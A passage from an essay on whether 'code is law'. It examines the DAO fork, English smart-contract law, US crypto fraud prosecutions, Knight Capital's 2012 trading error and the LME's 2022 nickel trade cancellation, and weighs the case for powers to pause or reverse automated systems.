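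The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, was less willing to equate what code means with what it does. *Smart legal contracts: Advice to Government* (2021) proposes that courts ask what a "reasonable coder" would think the code told the computer to do. In its example, Bob and Alice agree to a program that sends her 10 of his ether every week. After an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language, the program sends 5. Alice would have no grounds for complaint if code meant whatever it did, but under the Commission's test she can argue that Bob owes her the other 5.

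The reasonable coder test is most useful when a computer does something other than what the code appears to instruct, and less useful when the code itself contains the mistake. A reasonable coder would see that Ben's escrow program pays him when a parcel fails to arrive. But the Commission would let her consider the context, and nobody sets up an escrow to do that.

The Commission makes an exception for contract terms in low-level code that no human can read, and accepts that these mean whatever the code does. The DAO's terms referred to the code at a blockchain address, where Ethereum stores a version compiled for machines rather than the text that programmers write. Taken literally, the terms might fall within the exception, but the Commission expects that people who agree to code will usually mean the readable version.

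Consumers have more protection. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*, a law firm's summary of the advice, says that a business must put its written terms for consumers in plain and intelligible language, and code probably doesn't qualify. The Commission recommended that businesses provide an explanation in ordinary language, and warned that courts may find it unfair for a business to add that the explanation has no legal force. The DAO's terms contained a similar disclaimer. The consumer rules might not have applied to the fund, because no company ran it, but they show that clicking to accept such a clause doesn't always make it binding.

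The Commission suggests that when a contract turns out to be invalid, a court could order the parties to make an "equal and opposite" second transaction. This would return the money without altering the blockchain's record of the first payment, so it is compatible with the claim that blockchain transactions are final.

### Whether users also consented to the fork

In 2016, supporters of intervention also appealed to consent. Ethereum's rules let miners choose which transactions to put in a block, and no rule obliged them to process the attacker's. Supporters argued that everyone who joined the network, including the investors and the attacker, had accepted those rules and had therefore consented to the possibility that miners would refuse a withdrawal, and even to a fork.

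This reply works best for a single miner who leaves out a transaction, but another miner would probably include it. For the proposed freeze to hold, miners also had to reject blocks from anyone who processed a forbidden withdrawal. The hard fork went further and moved ether without its owners' signatures, which the existing rules did not allow. To extend the reply to the fork, supporters would have to say users had accepted any new rules most of the network might adopt. They could add Mitchell's observation that each user was free to join either side of the fork.

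A defender of finality can object that if joining a network means accepting whatever most of its computing power does, then Ethereum Classic's users consented when attackers rolled back more than a thousand blocks. Those users knew a rollback was possible, but they hadn't agreed to let anyone carry one out. This is a good objection, but it also applies to The DAO's investors, who knew at most that the program might have a flaw and hadn't agreed to let anyone use it to take their money. A defender who accepts this reasoning for Ethereum Classic's users must also accept it for The DAO's investors.

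The defender would do better to rely on the early promise that Ethereum's programs would run exactly as written. Miners who interfered could then be breaking that promise to users even if the software allowed it, just as Quoine broke its promise to B2C2. But the defender would then also have to count the promise of no fraud.

### Consent and rescue

Even if every user had read the code, understood the flaw and accepted the possible loss, it wouldn't follow that nobody should help them. A climber who accepts the risk of falling can't blame the landowner if she falls, but she hasn't refused rescue. If she did, the rescue team would need a strong reason to override her.

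Ben's ninety-nine waiting customers have not refused anything, and most would presumably be glad if the developer paused the program. Unlike Quoine, which made a written promise that B2C2 wanted kept, she has not promised to leave the program alone. The code that the customers accepted also included her pause key.

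## Whether courts treat what the code allows as lawful

Ben shipped nothing and collected Ana's 10 ether. If she sued him, he might make the permission claim, arguing that the money is his because the program paid him. The judges in *Quoine* did not need to rule on that claim because they were interpreting a contract. American criminal courts have come closer to ruling on it, in two prosecutions of people who took large sums from automated markets by using software in ways it allowed. Judges threw out the fraud charges in both cases, but their reasons support the permission claim much less than the results suggest.

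### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from automated trading programs on Ethereum in 12 seconds. Their method depended on who controls the order of transactions in a block. Ethereum had replaced its miners with validators seven months earlier. Each validator deposits 32 ether as security, and the software picks one at random to propose the next block.

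Traders can profit from the order of transactions. Suppose Ana offers to buy a token that costs $100 and will accept any price up to $105. A trading bot detects her waiting order and buys the token first, which pushes up the price. Ana's order then goes through at $105, and the bot sells at the higher price. Traders call this a sandwich. It works only if the three transactions happen in that order. Otherwise, the bot may be left with tokens that nobody will buy at the price it paid.

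Most validators use an add-on program called MEV-Boost to let others arrange their blocks. Bots send bundles of trades to builders, who assemble them into blocks, and an intermediary called a relay offers the blocks to the validator. The relay first shows the validator only a summary of the block, called a header. It releases the contents after the validator signs the header, so the validator shouldn't be able to read the trades and then rearrange them.

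*Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the brothers got around this. They placed eight bait orders that looked worth sandwiching. After the bots had bundled their own trades around the bait, the brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay handed over the contents without checking those fields. The brothers then swapped in their own transactions, so the bots made their purchases but not the profitable sales they had lined up. In one example from the trial, a bot had paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens when the brothers interrupted it.

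Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. They later added a charge concerning stolen property. The defense argued that cryptocurrency isn't "property" under the relevant statute. Prosecutors dropped that charge in May 2025 (Inner City Press, 2025), so no court ruled on that argument.

In their motion to dismiss, Steptoe's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the brothers said that the indictment did not identify a single false statement, that the bots had traded with other users, and that the bots' own trades had caused the losses. They also said that the supposed victims made their living at the expense of less sophisticated traders. The motion described the loss as one of expected profits. That is hard to accept for a bot that paid $2.3 million for tokens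 worth $8.25, since its operator lost capital as well as expected profit.

The jury could not agree, and the trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. Prosecutors wanted a new trial the following year, according to Law360's *USA v. Peraire-Bueno*. Instead, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all remaining charges on 16 November 2026 and closed the case.

### Why the false header was not fraud

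Wire fraud is the federal crime of using electronic communications to obtain someone's property by deception. It requires a material false statement, meaning roughly one that could influence whoever receives it. Clarke ruled that prosecutors had not proved there was one.

The bait orders could have counted as misrepresentation, since the brothers placed them to lure the bots. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions and observed that they "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct." On a futures exchange, it can be fraud to place an order while secretly planning to cancel it. DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group that submitted a brief for the brothers, explains that traders on those exchanges agree to rules requiring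 every order to be genuine, so placing an order implies that the trader means it. Ethereum users don't have to agree to such a rule.

The header was a better candidate because it contained false information. But Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", since the relay never read them. Similarly, a man who holds up a forged badge to a sleeping guard and walks into a warehouse didn't get in by deceiving the guard. A prosecutor could at least argue that the badge would have mattered if the guard had woken up, but a program that never reads a field can't react to what is in it.

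Prosecutors also argued that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to act honestly. Clarke rejected this "honest validator" theory, describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that cryptocurrency lawyers praised her for rejecting it. The money laundering charge also failed because it depended on the brothers having proceeds from a fraud.

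Clarke had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the government, and she concluded that even then it could not support a conviction for fraud. The brothers' supporters can fairly say that the government's own account of the 12 seconds did not describe a wire fraud. But Clarke did not hold that the money rightfully belonged to the brothers. She wrote that the question was not whether the conduct "was right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes."

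Her reasoning would also be an implausible basis for a right to the $25 million, because that right would depend on whether somebody else's program skipped a check. If the relay had checked the two fields and the brothers had filled them with false values that passed, the header might well have been a material lie, even though they would have taken the same money from the same bots.

### Mango Markets and the word "borrow"

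In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform where people could borrow cryptocurrency against other assets. Its program valued a borrower's assets at their market price, so anyone who could push up that price could borrow more.

In a simplified version of the scheme, Ben opens two accounts and uses them to take opposite sides of a bet on the price of an obscure token that costs $1. He then buys the token on other exchanges until it costs $10. One account now shows a large loss and the other a large profit. He borrows against the profit, withdraws the loan and abandons both accounts. When the token falls back to $1, the accounts hold almost nothing to repay the lenders. Eisenberg did much the same with MNGO, Mango's own token, and called it a "successful and legal trading strategy".

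A jury disagreed in 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, but not all for the same reason.

The two commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. They needed to show that an essential part of the crime had happened in their district, which includes Manhattan. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that they pointed to a contractor whose Manhattan staff had helped identify the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, who had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge held that neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg did. That ruling did not depend on what Mango's code allowed, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that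 the Justice Department could still consider prosecuting him again on those charges.

The decision may even have weakened the permission claim in market manipulation cases. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says a platform's functions can help determine what counts as fraud there, because they shape what its users expect of each other. But the court did not treat those functions as relevant to Eisenberg's effect on prices elsewhere. People trading MNGO on other exchanges had not accepted everything Mango's code allowed, even if Mango's users had.

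The wire fraud acquittal helps Eisenberg more. Besides the problem of venue, the judge found no material misrepresentation. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he reasoned that Mango had no terms of service and that nothing at trial showed its users had to promise to repay a loan. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the button could as easily have said "access collateral". He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about the value of his collateral, because the platform measured it itself.

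Prosecutors appealed. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intent to return what is borrowed, and that fraud does not require a written contract. They added that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral in their accounts until they repaid. This seems to me their best point. Under the DAO's terms, no explanation could add to the code, but the judge had found that Mango had no terms, so its guide was a natural place for users to learn what "borrow" meant.

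The brief also compared Mango's program to the software that banks use to approve loans. An applicant who invents a salary defrauds the bank even if no human reads the form. The comparison shows that a person can commit fraud through a machine, but it doesn't quite fit, because an invented salary is false and the price of MNGO really had risen. Prosecutors need to show that Eisenberg misled the lenders about something else, such as his intention to repay. Clarke compared the brothers' case with Eisenberg's in November 2026, so his acquittal presumably still stood then. If an appeal court restores the conviction, her comparison will be weaker, but her finding about the unread header fields doesn't depend on that comparison.

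### Fair warning and unwritten rules

The brothers had good arguments that don't require the permission claim. The DeFi Education Fund emphasized fair warning, the constitutional principle that people must be able to tell in advance what conduct is criminal. It relied on *United States v. Matthews*, a 1986 appeals court decision. Prosecutors had charged a man with breaking securities law because a document sent to shareholders did not disclose that he was guilty of an uncharged crime. The court held that the omission could not be a crime while no regulation required the disclosure.

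No regulation defined an honest validator either. According to the group, prosecutors had to infer the limits of acceptable conduct from software developers' intentions and traders' unspoken expectations. That is a serious danger, because a prosecutor who writes the rules after the event already knows who lost money and who took it. Developers would have to guess which of their projects might turn out to be felonies, and the group warned that some would leave the field or the country. Arvicco's question of who would decide which transactions are thefts applies to prosecutors as much as to a blockchain's users.

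Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the charges against the brothers, because the unusual circumstances did not in themselves violate their rights and it needed more facts to decide whether they had fair notice. This seems right, since otherwise the first person to commit an old crime with new technology would always go free. DeFi Education Fund accepts a version of this point, saying that selling nonexistent oceanfront property in Arizona is fraud whether the buyer pays through a bank or in ether.

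Coin Center (2025), another advocacy group that submitted a brief, went further and nearly asserted the permission claim outright. It told the court that "honest" is a technical term on blockchains for a participant who follows rules that software can check, such as the rule against spending the same coins twice. It added that everyone expects participants to seek as much profit as those rules allow. The brothers' validator had proposed two conflicting blocks, and the network automatically took part of its deposit, a penalty known as slashing. The brief said that "Ethereum has already adjudicated Defendants' conduct" and that the law should respect the finality of the result.

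But a penalty is poor evidence that someone did nothing wrong. Unlike a driver who pays $5 to park for an hour, a driver fined for blocking a hospital entrance hasn't bought the right to be there. Coin Center treats slashing as a price when it says that validators factor in the risk, and as a fine when it says that the network has already disciplined the brothers. If slashing was a fine, the code's rules classed part of what they did as misconduct. The penalty was also tiny compared with the $25 million gain. Even the full deposit of 32 ether, at the price in mid-November 2026, is worth about $57,000, or less than a quarter of one percent of that gain.

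Coin Center also pointed out that nobody had proposed a fork to reverse the brothers' trades. It contrasted this with the uproar over The DAO and suggested that a similar debate would have followed if the brothers had broken Ethereum's rules. The comparison doesn't work, because The DAO's attacker hadn't broken them either. The network processed the withdrawals as valid transactions, and its users reversed them anyway. The difference in 2023 probably had more to do with how much money was at stake and how few people sympathized with the operators of sandwich bots.

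The brief's argument from custom has a similar weakness. It cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which a court held tug owners responsible for not having working radios on board. Coin Center says that this duty at least followed a growing practice, whereas a duty on validators to be honest in the ordinary sense would contradict their practice. But according to the passage it quotes from the decision, only one line of tugs regularly carried radios, so the court was willing to find most of an industry careless. The court treated custom as evidence of what the owners should have done, but not as decisive. Coin Center is more persuasive when it says that courts should be slower to depart from custom in a criminal case, where the defendant may go to prison.

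A lack of fair warning is a reason not to imprison someone, but it doesn't give them a right to keep the money. If a town has no law against taking a neighbor's firewood, a judge shouldn't jail the first person who does it, but can still order them to return the wood.

### What an acquittal leaves open

The fraud cases depended on whether the defendants had deceived anyone, not on whether they had taken something that wasn't theirs. Ben took orders from a hundred customers, each of whom understood him to be promising to ship the goods. If he never meant to, a prosecutor could argue that he lied to all of them. A stranger who found another bug in the escrow program and withdrew the customers' ether without communicating with anyone would have a better defense to a fraud charge than Ben, but only because what he did looks more like theft.

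DeFi Education Fund said that the only existing law prosecutors could properly have used against the brothers was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids people to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access. The group thought that such a charge would be hard to prove. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had searched an official database for personal purposes, which he knew his department prohibited. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the question was whether he was allowed to access the information at all, whatever his reasons. DeFi Education Fund argued that the brothers had a stronger case than the officer, because they too had used a system in a way it enabled, and they hadn't broken a written policy.

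The comparison favors them less than it seems to, because the officer was allowed to use the database, while the relay was supposed to keep the block's contents from a validator until it had properly signed for them. A court could reasonably consider whether a defective signature counted as authorization. But it can't settle the question by pointing out that the system enabled the access, because every successful intruder does something the system enables. If that were enough, the Act would forbid almost nothing. A first offense of this kind generally carries a maximum sentence of five years, compared with twenty for wire fraud. The group reasonably complained that prosecutors had chosen the broader law with the heavier penalty.

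Victims can also seek their money without a criminal conviction. A civil court usually asks only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and it can order repayment without deciding that anybody committed a crime. Eisenberg returned $67 million, about 60% of what he took, in a settlement with the organization of users that governed Mango, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. This doesn't prove that he owed the money, because people settle for many reasons, including fear of prosecution. But he still maintained that his actions were legal, and he would have had no need to return the money if the code determined who was entitled to it.

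None of this decides whether the conduct was morally permissible. The best argument that it was permissible is that the bots and the brothers were like poker players. Bluffing would be dishonest in most of life but is fine at a poker table, because everyone there has agreed to a game that includes it. During the trial, Vitalik Buterin wrote that if code is law, then the bots and the brothers "are playing a fair game". The bots' operators had chosen a ruthless business and would have happily exploited the bait orders if those had come from Ana.

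The comparison fits the bait orders, which resemble a bluff, but getting the relay to reveal the block's contents was more like seeing another player's cards because the dealer was careless. Some groups of players might allow that too, but the justification would then be their consent rather than the fact that the dealer's mistake made it possible. The argument is weaker still for Mango, where Eisenberg took money that other users had deposited, because lending money on a platform doesn't amount to joining a contest in which anyone may take it. The bots' sandwiching of traders may explain why few people pitied their operators, but taking the operators' money didn't return any of it to those traders.

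Even if Eisenberg was entitled to all the money he took, that gave Mango's operators no reason to keep the platform running and let others do the same. Prosecutors noted in their brief that the operators paused it in response to his scheme.

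## Whether rules must be kept without exception to be trusted

The developer with the pause key might think that Ben is a thief and that nobody agreed to be robbed, and still leave his program running. Her reason would be that people can rely on programs only if nobody interferes with them, and that this reliance is worth more than the ninety-nine payments she could save this week. This is the best argument for non-intervention, because it admits that the harm is real and claims that preventing it would do more harm. It has four premises:

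1. A rule is useful because people can plan around it.
2. If someone has the power to make exceptions, people will ask for them.
3. People who expect a rescue take less care.
4. Whoever decides on exceptions gains power over everyone else.

The first premise is hard to deny. In *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, Burns writes that the chain's supporters in 2016 were defending the ability "to trust the record without trusting the recorder." A merchant who ships goods after receiving a final payment doesn't need to know who runs the network or whether the buyer has friends there.

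### Promises that become tempting to break

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a well-meaning authority can do better by giving up its freedom to choose. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defenses. But once people have built houses there, protecting them costs less than losing them, so the government builds levees after all. Builders expect this and ignore the announcement. By making the best choice available each time, the government ends up paying to protect houses it never wanted built.

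A developer who promises never to rescue her users has the same problem. If they expect her to rescue them anyway when the losses are large enough, they may deposit money in programs that nobody has checked. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost.

However, this is mainly an argument against having the power to intervene, and it gives much less support to someone who has that power and declines to use it. Ben's customers know about the pause key, so if the prospect of a rescue makes people careless, it has already done so. Leaving the program running on Monday would change their expectations only if they believed that she would do the same next time. The DAO's website promised "unstoppable code", but Ethereum's users reversed the theft within five weeks. A promise that people expect to be broken in a crisis encourages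 carelessness and gives them nothing to rely on.

Moral hazard also requires that the people being rescued could have taken more care. Ana could not have corrected the backwards test in the escrow program, so refusing to help her would teach her little except to avoid escrow programs. There are also ways to discourage risk without refusing help. A law could ban building on the flood plain, and a developer could limit deposits until somebody has audited her code.

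### Police, judge and jury

The second and fourth premises concern the people who would decide on exceptions. Arvicco asked who would be "the police, the judge and the jury" on a blockchain. In his examples, the community soon faces harder decisions, such as how fraudulent an investment scheme must be before someone shuts it down, and whether to tolerate a black market that sells marijuana and fake IDs but not one that sells cocaine. He thought a one-off exception would be even worse, because people would ask "whose buddy do you need to be" to get one.

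Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, made a similar argument about judges in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). He wanted them to decide cases by general rules where possible, instead of weighing all the circumstances of each case. He conceded that every general rule fits some cases badly. But people can learn a rule before they act, and a judge who has announced one must follow it even when the next case involves someone he would like to favor. Scalia also thought that people care intensely about equal treatment. He observed that children will put up with an arbitrary ban on television, but not with one that exempts a brother or sister.

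By that standard, the 2016 fork was a poor way to make an exception, because it rescued the victims of one very large theft and set no rule for smaller ones. But Scalia was arguing about how judges should decide cases, and he assumed there would be judges, as well as legislators to change bad rules. His argument supports pausing programs under general rules that apply to large and small victims alike, but it doesn't support having nobody to apply those rules.

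Todd was more worried about outsiders. Once Ethereum's developers had shown that they could freeze money, he asked, what would Buterin say to "the friendly FBI agent at the door" who wanted help with the next theft, or to a Russian official who wanted to freeze an American exchange's funds in retaliation for sanctions? McIntyre argues more generally in *Ethereum's Social Consensus vs Ethereum Classic's Code Is Law* that if a community can agree to make good changes, nothing prevents it from making any change at all.

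A fork works only if most of the network's operators install the new software, which prevents every transaction from becoming negotiable. Since the 2016 fork, Ethereum's users have not treated every transaction that way, and nobody even proposed a fork to reverse the Peraire-Bueno brothers' trades. McIntyre's evidence is that more than 70% of Ethereum's blocks came to be censored because of government sanctions. That is a serious concern for anyone who wants a neutral network, but it is weak evidence about the fork, since whoever assembles a block can leave transactions out whether or not anyone has ever reversed a theft. Todd's worry applies more strongly to the escrow developer, because an official who wants a pause has to persuade only her, rather than the thousands of people needed for a fork.

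### What a power to intervene is worth

If both the harm and the danger of interference are real, the question is partly one of size. Keeping a power to intervene pays when

q × L × s > r × V

where q is the chance of a harmful failure, L is the loss it would cause, s is the share of that loss a rescue would save, r is the chance of a wrongful intervention and V is what a wrongful intervention would cost.

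Suppose a lending program holds $50 million and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would lose all of it. If a developer with a pause key could save 70% of the money, the key would save an expected $350,000 a year (1% × $50 million × 70%). Suppose a wrongful pause would cost users $10 million. At a 3.5% chance per year, the expected cost of a wrongful pause would also be $350,000, so the developer should keep the key if the chance is lower and destroy it if the chance is higher.

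These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured r or q for a typical program. The inequality also leaves out moral hazard, because it assumes that failures are equally likely with or without the key. Without the key, users expect to lose $500,000 a year. With it, they expect to lose the 30% that a rescue can't save, or $150,000, plus $200,000 from wrongful pauses at the lower rate, for a total of $350,000. If the prospect of rescue made people so careless that failures became twice as likely, the unsaved losses would rise to $300,000 and the total to $500,000, the same as without the key. In this example, moral hazard would therefore have to double the failure rate to defeat the case for intervention.

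Other omissions are harder to correct. The inequality adds up everyone's money, so a loss to a gambler counts the same as an equal loss to someone who never chose the program. It also leaves out who pays for a mistake. V would have to include any damage a wrongful pause might do to trust in other developers' programs.

The inequality does help explain why a promise not to intervene is hard to keep. Once the failure has begun, its probability rises from 1% to 100%, and the rescue is worth $35 million instead of $350,000. The damage from becoming known as someone who gives in is still spread over future years. A developer who thinks only about the current emergency will nearly always intervene.

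### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Stock exchanges faced this temptation on 1 August 2012, when a software error cost Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, more than $460 million. The error was in Knight's router, a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, traces the error to an update that a technician failed to copy to one of eight servers.

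That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. The seven updated servers filled orders correctly, but on the eighth the signal started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

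Within about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff reacted, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

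Knight wanted the exchanges to cancel many of the trades, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). The SEC stuck to its rules, and most of the trades stood.

Those rules were a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The SEC reported that after the market closed that day, exchange officials agreed on a common standard for canceling trades. They canceled only trades priced more than 60% away from a reference price, usually the price of the last sale before the disruption.

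Choosing the limit afterwards could hurt traders who had helped to steady the market. Suppose a share had been trading at $40 and the exchanges canceled sales below $16. A trader bought it at $15 during the crash and resold it at $20. The exchanges would cancel her purchase but not her sale, so she would have to buy another share at the recovered price of $40 to deliver to her buyer. She would lose $20 instead of making $5. A trader who fears this will stop buying during a crash, when buyers are most needed. The exchanges therefore proposed fixed thresholds, which the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said would help traders know in advance which trades would stand.

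After Knight's losses, Schapiro said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that clear rules had guided the exchanges in deciding which trades to cancel and had given the market certainty. She also told a reporter that she had no concrete plans to change the rules on erroneous trades (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*). It's hard to think of a better case for letting a bad result stand. Knight's own carelessness had caused the error, while the people on the other side of its trades had done nothing wrong, and many had presumably made further trades that depended on the original ones.

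The case gives less support to the idea that bearing losses makes people careful. In October 2011, Knight had accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that fault but didn't consider more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders. Knight was only one firm, and others may have learned from its 2012 losses, but regulators did not rely on losses alone. They already required trading firms to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

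The case also does not support leaving a harmful program running. Canceling the trades would have hurt people who had relied on them, but nobody had a claim to keep trading with the router, so turning it off after five minutes would not have hurt anyone in that way. The SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it malfunctioned. American regulators thus upheld something close to the finality claim for the trades while expecting the firm to be able to stop the router that was making them.

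### The nickel trades of 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) made the opposite decision ten years later. On the morning of 8 March 2022, it canceled all that day's nickel trades, worth $12 billion according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. Bray reported in the South China Morning Post that the LME had canceled trades in one of its metals only once before in 145 years.

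Several firms, including the Chinese metals company Tsingshan, had sold large amounts of nickel for future delivery, expecting the price to fall. When it rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, they stood to lose more with every increase. Some bought nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. Traders call this a short squeeze. According to the leading judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (Males, 2024), nickel for delivery in three months had traded below $30,000 a tonne in the previous week. It closed at $48,078 on 7 March and reached $101,365 at 6:08 the next morning.

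The danger came from the exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, which stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees their trades. To protect itself, it requires members to deposit money, called margin, and to add more when prices move against them. At about $80,000 a tonne, members would have had to deposit $19.75 billion by nine o'clock. The exchange expected at least five to default and thought four more were at risk. LME Clear would then have had to take over the defaulters' positions and buy nickel to close them, which could have raised the price again and caused more defaults.

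Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, suspended trading at 8:15. He and his colleagues then had to decide what to do about the trades already made. Letting them stand and collecting margin at the new prices risked the chain of defaults. LME Clear refused to collect margin at Monday's price instead, because it would then be guaranteeing deals at up to $100,000 with deposits based on $48,000. Changing the prices of the trades would have bound traders to deals they had never made. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to Monday's close and canceled every trade made after midnight.

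Elliott Associates, a hedge fund that had sold nickel that morning, said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in profits. It sued and lost twice, and the LME's *Judicial review* records that the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025. Stephen Males, writing for a unanimous Court of Appeal, relied on a rule that let the exchange cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate", a power the law limited to exceptional cases. He reasoned that Elliott's rights had "proved to be less valuable than Elliott had hoped" but had not been taken away, because its right to be paid had always been subject to that rule and the exchange had used the rule lawfully.

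The exchange could answer most of Arvicco's questions. Chamberlain was the judge, the rulebook was the law, and Elliott could appeal to the courts. But the case also supports some of the fears behind those questions. Elliott complained that worried members had phoned Chamberlain that morning, and that at least one had urged him to cancel the trades, but nobody had asked for Elliott's views. The court accepted that there was no time for a proper hearing and that he had acted for the market as a whole. Even so, members who could phone him had a chance to influence his decision.

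The law also protected the exchange from paying damages unless it had acted in bad faith or violated human rights, so traders would usually have paid V, in the inequality, for an honest mistake. Someone who can make exceptions without paying for the wrong ones has a reason to make too many.

The morning's first intervention is even better evidence for strict rules. The exchange had automatic limits called price bands, which rejected trades too far from recent prices. The *Final Notice* (2025) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how traders asked the exchange's night staff in Hong Kong to let higher-priced trades through. The staff widened the bands several times and then switched them off at about 4:49, when nickel cost $60,000. Nobody had trained them to alert senior managers, who learned of it only around the following day. The price rose 44% in one 24-minute period.

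In this case, people asked for an override, got it, and removed the only automatic protection the market had. The FCA found that the price could not have risen so fast if the bands had worked as originally designed, although it considered the biggest cause of the turmoil to be large positions held outside the exchange. If the staff had kept the automatic rule, Chamberlain might not have needed to make his exception. But the rule was meant to stop trades, so the case supports enforcing safeguards strictly and gives no reason to let a harmful process run.

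The FCA fined the exchange about £9.2 million. Euronews (2023) reported that the exchange introduced daily price limits of 15% and began to require reports of positions held elsewhere. Some traders were not reassured. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) reports that after the first judgment, Elliott complained about "an absence of trade certainty", and Jane Street, another trading firm that had sued, said traders needed confidence that exchanges would respect trades made in good faith. Both firms had large sums at stake, but they were describing the harm that the argument from reliability predicts.

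### Rules that include their own exceptions

Critics of non-intervention answer the argument from reliability by saying that an override with stated conditions is itself a rule. A rule that all trades stand unless the price was more than 60% from the last sale is still predictable. Traders were hurt in 2010 because nobody had told them that threshold in advance. By 2012 the exchanges had rules for exceptions, and they followed those rules when they refused to make an exception for Knight.

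Ethereum Classic's supporters accept this reasoning for their own network. Burns writes that "vulnerabilities must be patched" and that stability doesn't mean stagnation. The chain's declaration rules out forks to correct programs running on it, so someone must decide whether a given fault is in the network or in a program. That distinction may be sensible, but it shows that people can trust a rule with an exception.

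A defender of strict rules can answer that emergencies are the cases nobody foresaw when writing the conditions. The LME's staff treated the price bands as protection against typing errors and faulty trading programs. The trades on 8 March were intentional, so the staff thought they should let them through. The power Chamberlain used was broad enough for the emergency because it was worded so generally. Elliott argued that the exchange should have published a policy on when it would cancel trades, and Males replied that exceptional circumstances are hard to define and that it "may even be undesirable to attempt to do so."

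This is a real difficulty for the reply. Males thought that if Elliott had considered the rule, it should have realised that the exchange might cancel its trades. But Elliott couldn't have learned from the rule at what price that would happen. It made its first trade of the day at 4:23, when the exchange's own staff were treating the rising prices as genuine. People who read a condition such as "in exceptional cases" know that an exception is possible, but the condition doesn't help them plan for it.

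Rule-makers may not be able to list every emergency, but they can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who may act, what that person may do, how long the intervention may last and who will review it. ZKsync, for example, limits freezes to seven days. Users still can't predict when a freeze will happen, but they know how long it can last.

They can also allow more discretion to stop a process than to undo its results. People make plans around completed payments, so reversing one can upset a long series of later deals, while a halt leaves those payments in place. Elliott claimed $456 million over the cancellation. It also challenged the finding of disorder behind the suspension of trading, but not the suspension itself.

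Stopping a process still has drawbacks. The nickel market stayed closed for eight days, and anyone who needed to trade on the exchange had to wait. Even with trading suspended on 8 March, LME Clear still had to decide how much margin to collect on trades already made. Halting differs less from reversing when users have been promised that the system will keep running, as with a program that lets borrowers add collateral before a deadline.

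The escrow program is a much easier case. Pausing it on Monday afternoon would not reverse any completed payment, so Ben would keep Monday's 10 ether, though Ana could sue him for it. Users of the developer's other programs might reasonably wonder when she would pause those. She could tell them that she will stop a program that pays sellers for parcels that never arrived, a rule that would be a problem only for sellers like Ben.

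## When following a rule to the letter defeats its purpose

The escrow developer could announce that she will pause any program that pays a seller for parcels that never arrived. Following even that sensible rule to the letter would sometimes lead her to the wrong decision. She would have to pause a working program that pays a seller for concert tickets sent by email, because no parcel ever arrives. The rule also wouldn't cover a program that pays a seller for boxes of sand, because those parcels do arrive.

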